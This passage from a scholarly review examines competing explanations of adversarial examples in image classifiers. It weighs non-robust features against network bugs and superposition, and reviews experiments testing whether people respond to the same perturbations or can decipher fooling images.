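If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the photographs should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues let a robust network select the ones to keep. For each training photograph x they started from another photograph, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

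‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where x_r is the image under construction and g gives the activity of the robust network's last layer before the class scores. The finished image x_r takes the label of x. It should contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the starting photograph is unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way with a standard network. The control images still look like the random photographs they started from, so most of them seem mislabelled.

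| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row shows that changing the data alone can produce some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does. Later work found even less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built robust datasets and tested the resulting networks with a stronger, standard set of attacks at a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. Networks with ordinary supervised training kept only about 12% accuracy. The relabelling experiment is better evidence for the account.

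### Leaks and bugs

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code.

Their objections concern its interpretation. A targeted perturbation might also strengthen robust features slightly, and a new network could learn from those. In the toy case with random new labels, the attacker moves x₁ by 0.2 towards the new label, which creates a weak correlation between x₁ and that label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A classifier trained on only these features of the randomly relabelled images scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10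 photographs. That is more than a third of the full network's 63.3%, and features from a deep robust network might account for more.

With the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Under that rule, robust features initially strongly indicate the old class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team reply that they designed the fixed rule to exclude such leaks. The lower figure of 43.7% is therefore the one that supports their claim. Later experiments in other laboratories with the same kind of rule gave results as low as about 22%, which is still above chance.

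Nakkiran raised a different objection, that some adversarial examples involve no predictive pattern at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked one network while using ten others, trained from different random starts, as a brake. Each step of the attack lowered

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

so that the target network f moved towards the wrong class t while the other networks fᵢ kept the correct label y. With a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the fresh network classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 23.7% with ordinary perturbations. It had learned from the visible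 objects instead, and gave 75.9% of test photographs the next class on the list, as its training labels had taught it to.

Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple rule can still tell the two classes apart when every pixel is changed by up to 0.9. But a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01.

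Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that many adversarial examples use a predictive feature, not that all do, and they conclude that repairing a network's bugs will not remove the problem. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, as their account of transfer predicts.

The definition is weaker than the experiments. Goh shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a useless, fragile one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although nothing fragile in it predicts the label. In the toy case, a third number that is +0.1 or −0.1 at random can be scaled up by ten and averaged with x₁. When the mixture is scaled to a variance of 1, its usefulness is 0.8/√2, or 0.57, but its sensitivity is 11/√2, or 7.8. An attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers its correlation with the label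 to about −1. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their fixed-rule experiment excludes such mixtures even though the definition allows them. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part, so a new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs.

Another commentator, Eric Wallace, showed that a second network can also learn to classify real images from the first network's wrong labels, or from the labels it gives to an unrelated set of pictures. This suggests that the relabelled images mainly pass on what the first network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues agree that something like this happens, but argue that the first network can pass on features that work on new photographs only if it had already learned them.

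### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often a standard attack exploits a predictive feature and how often it finds a bug. For every network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starts. They compared the four networks' average output on the original image with their average output on the perturbed one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They then divided the result by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' outputs about as much as swapping in a real image of the new class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation changes only the attacked network's output, which indicates a bug.

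The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

| Budget, maximum norm | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Most of the smallest perturbations that fool a standard network are therefore bugs, but almost none are at 8/255, a common budget in robustness tests. Small changes to the image also often undo bugs. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while examples built by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label about 86% of the time.

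Sharpness-aware minimisation provides further evidence that bugs and reliance on fragile features are separate weaknesses. This method trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its input, change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average perturbation needed to alter a predictive feature stayed at a Euclidean length of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

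The same measure helps explain the weakness of the robust training sets. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on such a set was 2.0% accurate under attacks with a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to make the set. Fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks on the new network were bugs, so it had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none.

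The score is based on the assumption that whatever fools several networks of one design must be a pattern in the data. But networks that share a design and a training method could also share a weakness that comes from the method. The score separates out the quirks of a single network, but it does not distinguish a property of photographs from a tendency common to all networks of that type.

### Whether the patterns are real

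Li and colleagues tested this by training networks with labels and by three methods that need none. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They used each method to train networks on two datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, one with robust features and one with non-robust features. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from original photographs.

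On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 on this ratio under every learning method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. On a harder set with 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labelled training but 0.074 with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method, comparable to a meaningless mark planted in every picture of a class.

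This shows that the patterns are less general than an outline or a colour, but they may still predict the label. In a set built from non-robust features, the visible part of each picture is unrelated to its label, and the relevant pattern is very faint. A network that learns by filling in missing patches is likely to learn mostly about the visible part, because it has no labels to train it to use the faint pattern. We would therefore expect a low score even if that pattern were a genuine sign of the class. The poor transfer between methods is harder to explain away, because it suggests that networks with different training objectives rely on different patterns in the same photographs.

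The patterns may instead be closer to human vision than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The fragment means nothing to a person when an attacker adds it on its own, but in photographs it appears with the rest of the dog. To test this, they trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

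With random new labels, the networks scored about 21% to 23% on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets. With the fixed rule, which controls for leaks, they scored only 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The result was clearer on nine groups of ImageNet photographs, where the fixed-rule network scored 22% to 24% against a chance level of 11%. The test assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. However, they cite the work on entanglement to support their own explanation that robust features contain fragile ones, so a training set that includes the robust features also includes the fragile ones. If this is right, people and networks may often use the same part of the picture at different scales, and a slight human response to the perturbations would be less surprising.

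Some of the patterns may also be artefacts, which are systematic effects of an instrument's interaction with the world. For example, a passing train's horn seems to change pitch even though the horn's own pitch stays constant, and anyone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. In a closer parallel from signal processing, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden step always overshoots next to the step, however many waves it includes. The overshoot shows exactly where the step is but gives the wrong height.

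Non-robust features could predict the class of a photograph and still be products of the way networks process images. The relabelling experiment cannot exclude this, because the same kind of system produces the perturbations and learns from them. One way to test this is to vary network designs and training methods widely and see which patterns keep appearing. Li and colleagues' comparison is a start. But a pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to most people.

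### Several features in the same units

A more mechanical explanation starts with how networks store features. A layer with n units can represent more than n features if each feature is a direction in the layer's activity instead of a single unit, which researchers call superposition. More than n directions cannot all be perpendicular in n dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference normally does little harm because few features are active in any one image. Superposition seems to be common. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a widely used network that computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 values.

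An attacker can make the interference add up. If a perturbation activates feature i by a small amount δᵢ, and that feature's direction overlaps with the target's by εᵢ, the target's activity rises by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. Fifty features with an overlap of 0.1, each activated by 0.2, raise the target by 50 × 0.02 = 1, although each contributes only 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels, while here it applies to features inside the network.

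*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but it left open how much superposition explains vulnerability in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to networks that had to compress 100 input values into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the inputs sparser, so that fewer values were active at once, generally increased superposition and vulnerability together, and adversarial training reduced both.

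The evidence from real networks is indirect because nobody can yet adjust their superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than those of non-robust versions, which suggests that the robust versions' features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

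The superposition account attributes the weakness to how the network stores features, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute much of it to the data. The two are compatible if adversarial training works by making a network drop its fragile features, which would leave fewer to store. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tested this with the same kind of artificial network, making 30 of the 100 inputs strong and 70 weak. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at each of four levels of sparsity. At two of those levels, a network with standard training kept all 100.

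This is a neat demonstration but weak support for the claim about photographs. The weak inputs were fragile by construction: the strong inputs were 30 times as strong, and the attacker could change the whole input by up to a tenth of its average length, which could easily overwhelm any weak input. The networks also had no labels to predict, so the experiment could not show whether fragile patterns help with classification.

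### The price of matching people

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about a large share of adversarial examples, networks and people differ in the evidence they use, and a network that ignores the evidence people ignore may become less accurate. A simple model from their paper shows how this happens. The images of two classes come from two bell-shaped distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the images vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and if the directions vary independently, this weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training replaces Σ with

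Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as the budget grows. In effect, the classifier treats every direction as noisier than it is, and this matters most for directions with very little noise.

In one example, the first direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. With the ordinary weights of 1 and 40, the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An average image of the first class has a score of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, so a change of 0.2 in the second direction lowers the score by 8 and reverses the answer. With 1/λ set to 0.04, the weights become about 0.93 and 1.95. The same image now has a score of 1.12, and no perturbation of length 0.2 can lower it by more than 0.43. But accuracy on unaltered images falls to 88.6%, because the classifier now makes little use of the second direction,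 which separates the classes better than the first.

The loss need not be this large for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe other problems in which a perfectly accurate classifier can also be perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find it. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The leading robust network on RobustBench is only about one point less accurate than the standard network listed there, but it was trained on far more images. The fragile patterns may add little accuracy when a network has enough data to learn the robust ones well.

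Supporters of the first view, that networks and people recognise objects differently, can accept nearly all of this. A model of human vision that relies on patterns people do not use is still a poor model, however well those patterns predict the label. The two views disagree about whether the network has malfunctioned. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decide which changes to an image should not matter, and ordinary training does not give the network this information. They also argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot interpret, any explanation of its decisions that makes sense to people will leave out part of what determined them.

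## The view that people respond weakly to the same perturbations

Both previous views assume that small perturbations hardly affect people. Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had tested this thoroughly, and they saw reasons to doubt it. A perturbation that fools many networks of different designs may carry real information about the class it points to. Some of these perturbations also look meaningful. In one earlier example, networks classified a perturbed photograph of a cat as a computer, even after it was rotated and rescaled, and the perturbation had added details that looked like computer parts. If people pick up some of the same information, they should lean slightly towards the class the attacker chose, even while they still see the original object.

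On this view, networks and people give different weights to the same evidence. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a perturbed photograph as a mixture of two signals, in which the visible object is predominant and the perturbation is subordinate. The perturbation determines the network's answer, while people answer according to the visible object. To detect a human response to the perturbation, an experimenter has to weaken the visible object's influence or make the object irrelevant to the answer.

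### Brief displays

Elsayed and colleagues weakened this view with an experiment that used brief, masked displays. Each session used one of three pairs of classes, which were cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. A photograph appeared with no perturbation, with a perturbation of 32 levels towards the other class of the pair, or with the same kind of perturbation upside down. In a fourth condition, the perturbation was 40 levels and neither answer was correct. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog.

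The researchers kept a perturbed photograph only if it fooled all ten of their networks, or at least seven of the ten in the condition with no correct answer.

The table shows how many participants were less accurate on perturbed photographs than in each of the two other conditions that had a correct answer. The last column gives the share of perturbed photographs that misled two further networks not used to make the perturbations.

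| Pair | Participants | Less accurate than with no perturbation | Less accurate than with a flipped perturbation | Test networks misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87% and 89% |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85% and 87% |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57% and 74% |

If flipping the perturbation made no difference, only about half of the participants in each row would have done worse with the unflipped version. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for the pets and the vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Across the three pairs, people's error rates were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped perturbation. Individual images could have a larger effect. For example, four of the six people who briefly saw one perturbed spider called it a snake.

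When neither answer was correct, people in all three pairs of classes chose the one that the perturbation pointed to more than half the time. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. People also answered fastest where the bias was strongest, which Elsayed and colleagues interpret as a sign of confidence.

Spiders and snakes therefore produced the strongest bias but the least certain loss of accuracy. This pair had the fewest participants, which may fully explain the result. But the two measures may also reflect different effects, since a perturbation can add slight evidence for a new class or weaken the evidence for the old one.

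A reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that cats and dogs look alike at a glance, so people might confuse them even without the perturbation. The control with the perturbation flipped upside down answers this objection for trials with a correct answer, because flipping the perturbation doesn't change how alike the animals look.

The objection is stronger for the aeroplane trials. Suppose a photograph of a teddy bear already looks a little like a dog. An attack towards "dog" is then more likely to fool seven networks than an attack towards "cat", so the photograph is more likely to enter the experiment as a "dog" picture. People would then tend to choose "dog" even if the perturbation had no effect on them. The experiment did not include unperturbed versions of these photographs, which could have revealed such a bias. The size of the bias depends on how many attacks failed,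 and would be small if few did.

### One experiment in two papers

Experiment 1 in Veerabadran and colleagues' 2023 paper is the experiment that Elsayed and colleagues first presented in 2018, according to the 2023 paper's data statement. Both papers report 38 participants, with 35, 24 and 32 in the three groups. The two papers therefore contain only one experiment with these brief displays, and the 2023 result is not a replication. All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the 2023 paper, which has eleven authors, so most of the direct evidence for this view comes from overlapping teams.

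The later paper is more cautious about the result, because such large perturbations may hide important details, and may hide fewer when flipped. To check this, the researchers repeated the cat and dog test with 50 online participants and no time limit. People made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed photographs and 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations.

This gap of 4.6 points is within the range found with brief displays. If hidden detail causes the gap, it could also explain much of the lost accuracy in the original experiment. Hidden detail would not easily explain the aeroplane trials, because an aeroplane has no cat or dog features to hide.

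### Two versions of one photograph

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues made the visible object irrelevant by having participants compare two versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. They computed the perturbations on six networks together, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Online participants view images on different screens and from different distances, so the attack randomly rotated, rescaled and shifted the image at each step. This favours perturbations that still work after such changes.

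Each person judged 96 pairs, plus eight with an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the bias over all four budgets, in percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Bias | Correlation with a network, image by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.13 |
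| 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same with the perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.29 |
| 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Each experiment rules out an explanation that another leaves open. In Experiment 2, people answer a natural question about which of two pictures of a cat looks more like a cat. But the perturbation towards "cat" might sharpen the picture while the other perturbation blurs it, and people might choose the sharper one.

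Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its left-right mirror image, which has the same size and texture. This is a stricter control than turning the pattern upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph are usually more alike than the top and bottom. The unmirrored pattern could still be easier to see. A further test found that images with the unmirrored pattern did look more distorted, but that people had not based their choices on the distortion.

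In Experiment 4, participants saw the same pair in different blocks of trials, and chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others. Someone who always prefers the sharper or more distorted picture would choose the same one both times. People's choices shifted with the question, so this experiment is the best evidence that the perturbations push people towards a particular class. It also avoids the selection problem of the aeroplane trials, because both versions come from the same photograph.

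The bias was above chance for every class tested in all three experiments, and it grew with the perturbation budget. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual images produced the result of Experiment 4, or that more conspicuous perturbations had more effect.

### What the correlations can show

The last column of the table shows the results of a stricter test, which was whether the images that most affect a network also most affect people. The researchers ranked the images by their effect on people and by their effect on a network that they had not used to make the perturbations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. All three correlations were positive and statistically reliable, but low.

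The human scores are very noisy, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean poor agreement. The correlation of 0.18 for Experiment 4 covers 1,536 items, with about 24 judgements each if the trials were spread evenly. With so few judgements, chance alone scatters the scores by about 10 percentage points. If the true effect varied between images by 5 points, even a perfect model of human choices would reach a correlation of only about 0.44. The observed 0.18 should be compared with a noise ceiling like this one rather than with 1.

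The correlations could also overstate the agreement. They appear to combine all four budgets, since 1,536 is four budgets times four classes times 96 images. Larger perturbations have more effect on people and usually on networks. This alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the network's responses did not predict which of two equally large perturbations would affect people more. Separate correlations for each budget would show how much agreement remains.

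### How large the effect is

At the smallest budget of 2 levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. A person would score 52% by detecting a difference on 4% of trials and guessing on the rest. The same calculation gives a detection rate of about 71% for the network. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), gives the human bias at this budget as 2 to 3%.

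Nobody could notice an effect this small in their own choices. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. One person would need to judge about 2,400 pairs to distinguish a rate of 52% from guessing by the usual statistical standard. The experiment could detect the effect because 389 people made about 9,300 choices at this budget, assuming the four budgets were equally common. Guessing would give about 4,670 predicted choices, and a rate of 52% gives about 4,850.

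The comparison with the network confounds sensitivity with consistency. A network computes an exact score for each image, so it makes the same choice every time, even when the scores barely differ. A person's judgement varies from trial to trial, and inattention pulls the average towards 50%. A network could therefore choose much more consistently than a person without being more sensitive.

But consistency does not explain the whole gap. People made relatively few errors when classifying single images perturbed by 16 levels, whereas networks usually change their answer completely. The evidence for shared sensitivity therefore shows a slight preference between two pictures, which does not reduce the difference in recognition.

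Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people respond much less. People learn from a richer visual world than a collection of photographs, and they use vision for many purposes besides naming objects. Typical classifiers represent depth and separate objects indirectly at best. Most also lack the feedback connections found in the visual cortex. The researchers cite work in which reducing each of these differences made networks more robust, but they did not test which of the differences matters for people.

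They also warn that a bias too weak to notice in one person could still matter across a large population. For example, an attacker might try to make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. They did not test such judgements, and the two pictures in their experiments differed only in the perturbation. In everyday life, the visible content of a photograph would usually have far more influence than the perturbation.

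### Which networks predict people better

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether the type of network matters by comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from different image patches. The two models were trained on the same data and were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%.

When the researchers repeated the design of Experiment 4 with each type of network, people chose the predicted image on 51.5% of trials with convolutional networks and 52.5% with self-attention networks. Both figures are reliably above 50%, but the difference between them is not statistically reliable.

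In Experiment 5, 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, both perturbed towards the same class but each with a different type of network, and chose the one that looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version on about 60% to 63% of trials, a much larger effect than in any of the other paired tests.

The researchers suggest that self-attention networks represent images more as people do, particularly by relying more on shape. On pictures such as a cat with elephant skin, the self-attention model had a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional model.

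Perturbations from self-attention also tended to follow the edges of objects. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation while preserving its strong edges, ran a standard edge detector on the result, and counted the edge elements, which were more numerous with self-attention. People tended to prefer the version with more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16.

The large preference in Experiment 5 probably doesn't measure category information alone. Both versions in Experiment 5 point to the same class, so only the difference in how much information they carry should affect the choice. In the Experiment 4 design, the two versions point to different classes, which should make them easier to tell apart, yet the bias was about 2 points, compared with more than 10 in Experiment 5.

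Experiment 5's larger perturbation budget of 16 levels may explain part of this. Another possible reason is that people who have to find a cat in a picture without one choose the version with more visible structure. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two kinds of image, but this does not rule out a general preference for edges.

Experiment 5 lacks the control that makes Experiment 4 convincing. In Experiment 4, a second question about the same pair reverses the predicted choice. If participants in Experiment 5 also chose the self-attention version when asked about a class that neither perturbation pointed to, their preference would not depend on the class. Until someone runs that test, Experiment 5 is better evidence that people notice edges than that they represent objects the way a transformer does.

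### From a bias to shared features

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to "subtle, higher-order statistics of natural images". The simplest image statistics, such as average brightness and contrast, describe single pixels. Higher-order statistics describe how groups of pixels vary together, for example when short edges line up along a curve. The researchers argue that similarity between the networks and the brain cannot be the main reason for this shared sensitivity, because self-attention networks process images less like the visual cortex than convolutional networks do, yet predict people's choices at least as well. People and both types of network have learned from similar visual material, so common regularities in that material are a natural explanation.

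This explanation agrees with the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real patterns, and adds that people respond to them slightly. But "higher-order statistics" covers almost everything in an image beyond brightness and contrast. The explanation does not identify the pattern that people and the network both respond to, or show that this pattern is what changes the network's answer.

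A perturbation has many components, and people and networks may respond to different ones. Suppose a perturbation towards "cat" consists mostly of fine texture that people cannot interpret, plus a faint curve that looks like an ear. The texture might cause nearly all of the network's error, and the curve all of the human bias. The network might also respond to the curve, making it a shared feature, even if it contributed little to the network's error. Reznik and colleagues make the related point that effects can transfer to people through a partial correspondence even if people and networks draw category boundaries differently.

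Participants in Experiment 4 could also have relied on a very general cue, because each of the four class pairs contained an animal and a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. Animals tend to have curved outlines and irregular textures, while manufactured objects tend to have more straight lines and smooth surfaces. A person who chose the version with more curves for "cat" and the one with more straight lines for "truck" would score above chance without detecting anything specific to cats or trucks.

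Such a cue would still be a shared feature, but a much less interesting one than a pattern that distinguishes a cat from other animals. The 2018 experiment did use more similar pairs, such as cats and dogs, but it also used much larger perturbations and did not fully control for image selection.

The questions were odd. In one example from Elsayed and Mozer, people see two almost identical photographs of an omelette and choose the more cat-like one. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that participants may interpret such a question in different ways. Such differences would mostly add noise and make the true effect look smaller, so they do not explain the bias.

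But the question may also change what people do. Someone searching an omelette for traces of a cat may find a curve that would never affect how they normally see an omelette. Elsayed and Mozer compare the result with other evidence that people use perceptual signals too weak to notice. The experiments show that people can use such a signal when they have no other information, but not that it influences ordinary recognition.

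Some human vulnerability to adversarial examples would not be surprising. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or artificial, must have adversarial examples if it sometimes makes errors on noisy images. The argument does not imply that people and networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations, so the informative part of the study's result is that the perturbations shifted both in the same direction.

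### Tests by other researchers

Gaziv and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a nine-way task that shows one image at a time. Perturbations from a standard convolutional network had no targeted effect on people and disrupted their answers only very weakly. This was true up to a Euclidean length of 30, slightly more than the largest budget in the paired experiments. Perturbations from robust networks changed most answers at the same maximum length.

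Gaziv and colleagues' result does not contradict that of Veerabadran and colleagues. A participant who can see a dog and has "dog" among the options has little reason to use a faint hint of a cat, and people also made few errors in Veerabadran and colleagues' direct test. Gaziv and colleagues computed each perturbation on one standard network, whereas the paired experiments used perturbations computed on six networks together, which should make transfer more likely. Their result limits how large the effect of perturbations from a standard network could be under fairly natural conditions, but it neither confirms nor refutes the small bias in paired choices.

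*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a much larger effect. People often failed to give perturbed CIFAR-10 images their original labels, whereas Elsayed and colleagues found that people with enough time are generally not misled. The study concludes that comparisons on such images may underestimate how close networks are to human performance, because the original labels no longer match what people see.

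CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the original object is often hard to recognise, and a perturbation can cover much of what identifies it. The images had also fooled state-of-the-art networks, which in robustness research are normally adversarially trained. People respond strongly to perturbations made using such networks, so the finding is weak evidence about standard networks. It does show that a small perturbation can change an image's true class.

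### What would settle the question

The distinction between predictive features and bugs suggests a direct test of what people respond to in these perturbations. An experimenter could repeat the paired design of Experiment 4 with ordinary perturbations and with Nakkiran's perturbations of the same size, which fool one network but hardly ever transfer to others. If people respond to patterns that predict the class, only the ordinary perturbations should bias them, but both kinds might if people respond to incidental edges and curves.

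More similar pairs of classes would test how specific the shared information is. Perturbing an image of an omelette towards either "cat" or "dog" would remove the contrast between animals and manufactured objects. If the bias persisted with small perturbations, that would be much stronger evidence that people respond to a feature specific to cats. Its disappearance would suggest that they respond to a broader cue.

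Researchers could also divide each perturbation into the part that forms visible edges and the remaining fine texture, and test both parts on people and networks. If the shared-feature explanation is right, the part that biases people should also cause a substantial share of the network's errors. If the edges alone bias people and the texture alone fools the network, the perturbation pushes both toward the same answer for largely separate reasons. Brain recordings might help distinguish these cases, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a difference between robustified and standard networks.

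A stricter version of the image-by-image comparison would keep the budget fixed and collect several hundred judgements for each pair instead of about 24. To pass, the network would have to outperform a simple count of edges and curves at predicting which perturbations affect people most. With 400 judgements per pair, chance scatter would fall from about 10 percentage points to 2.5, small enough to tell a poor prediction from a noisy measurement.

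## Whether people can tell what a network sees in a meaningless image

Unlike a perturbed photograph, a fooling image shows no original object, so people can respond only to the pattern that the network classifies. Nguyen and colleagues called some of their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but did not test this on people. Zhou and Firestone tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) and reported that most people could match the network's label more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed their data and ran five new experiments. They concluded that people make educated guesses from a few visible features, and that agreement with the network depends heavily on which images and answer options the experimenter chooses.

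### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In seven, they told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess its answer for each image. Unlike the images of Elsayed and colleagues, these were not designed with human vision in mind.

The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each image appeared with the network's label and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

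Colour alone could explain some of this agreement. People might call an orange-yellow blob a bagel instead of a pinwheel only because bagels are that colour. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell, but most people still chose the network's first label more often than its second. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence that people notice "deeper features" than colour.

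Next, they showed all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another answered the question "What is this?" The two groups did about equally well, so the result does not depend on asking people to imagine a machine. In the first group, the network's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The remaining experiments tested other kinds of image:

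- **Television static.** People saw eight static-like images together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the image that best fitted the label. They improved with practice over the eight trials.
- **Digits.** An attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels in each of 100 handwritten digits, and a network misread them. People chose which other digit the machine had seen.
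- **Photographs.** A small patch of noise in one corner had changed a network's answer for 22 photographs, for example from a subway train to a milk can. People chose between the wrong label and a random one.
- **Three-dimensional objects.** People saw three views of a computer-generated object with an altered surface, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. They chose between two labels, as with the photographs.

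Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone thinking it is one. They therefore do not claim that people recognise a bagel in the orange-yellow blob. Neither the classifier nor the participants could express this difference, because both had to pick a label. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could have named the network's classes without seeing any options.

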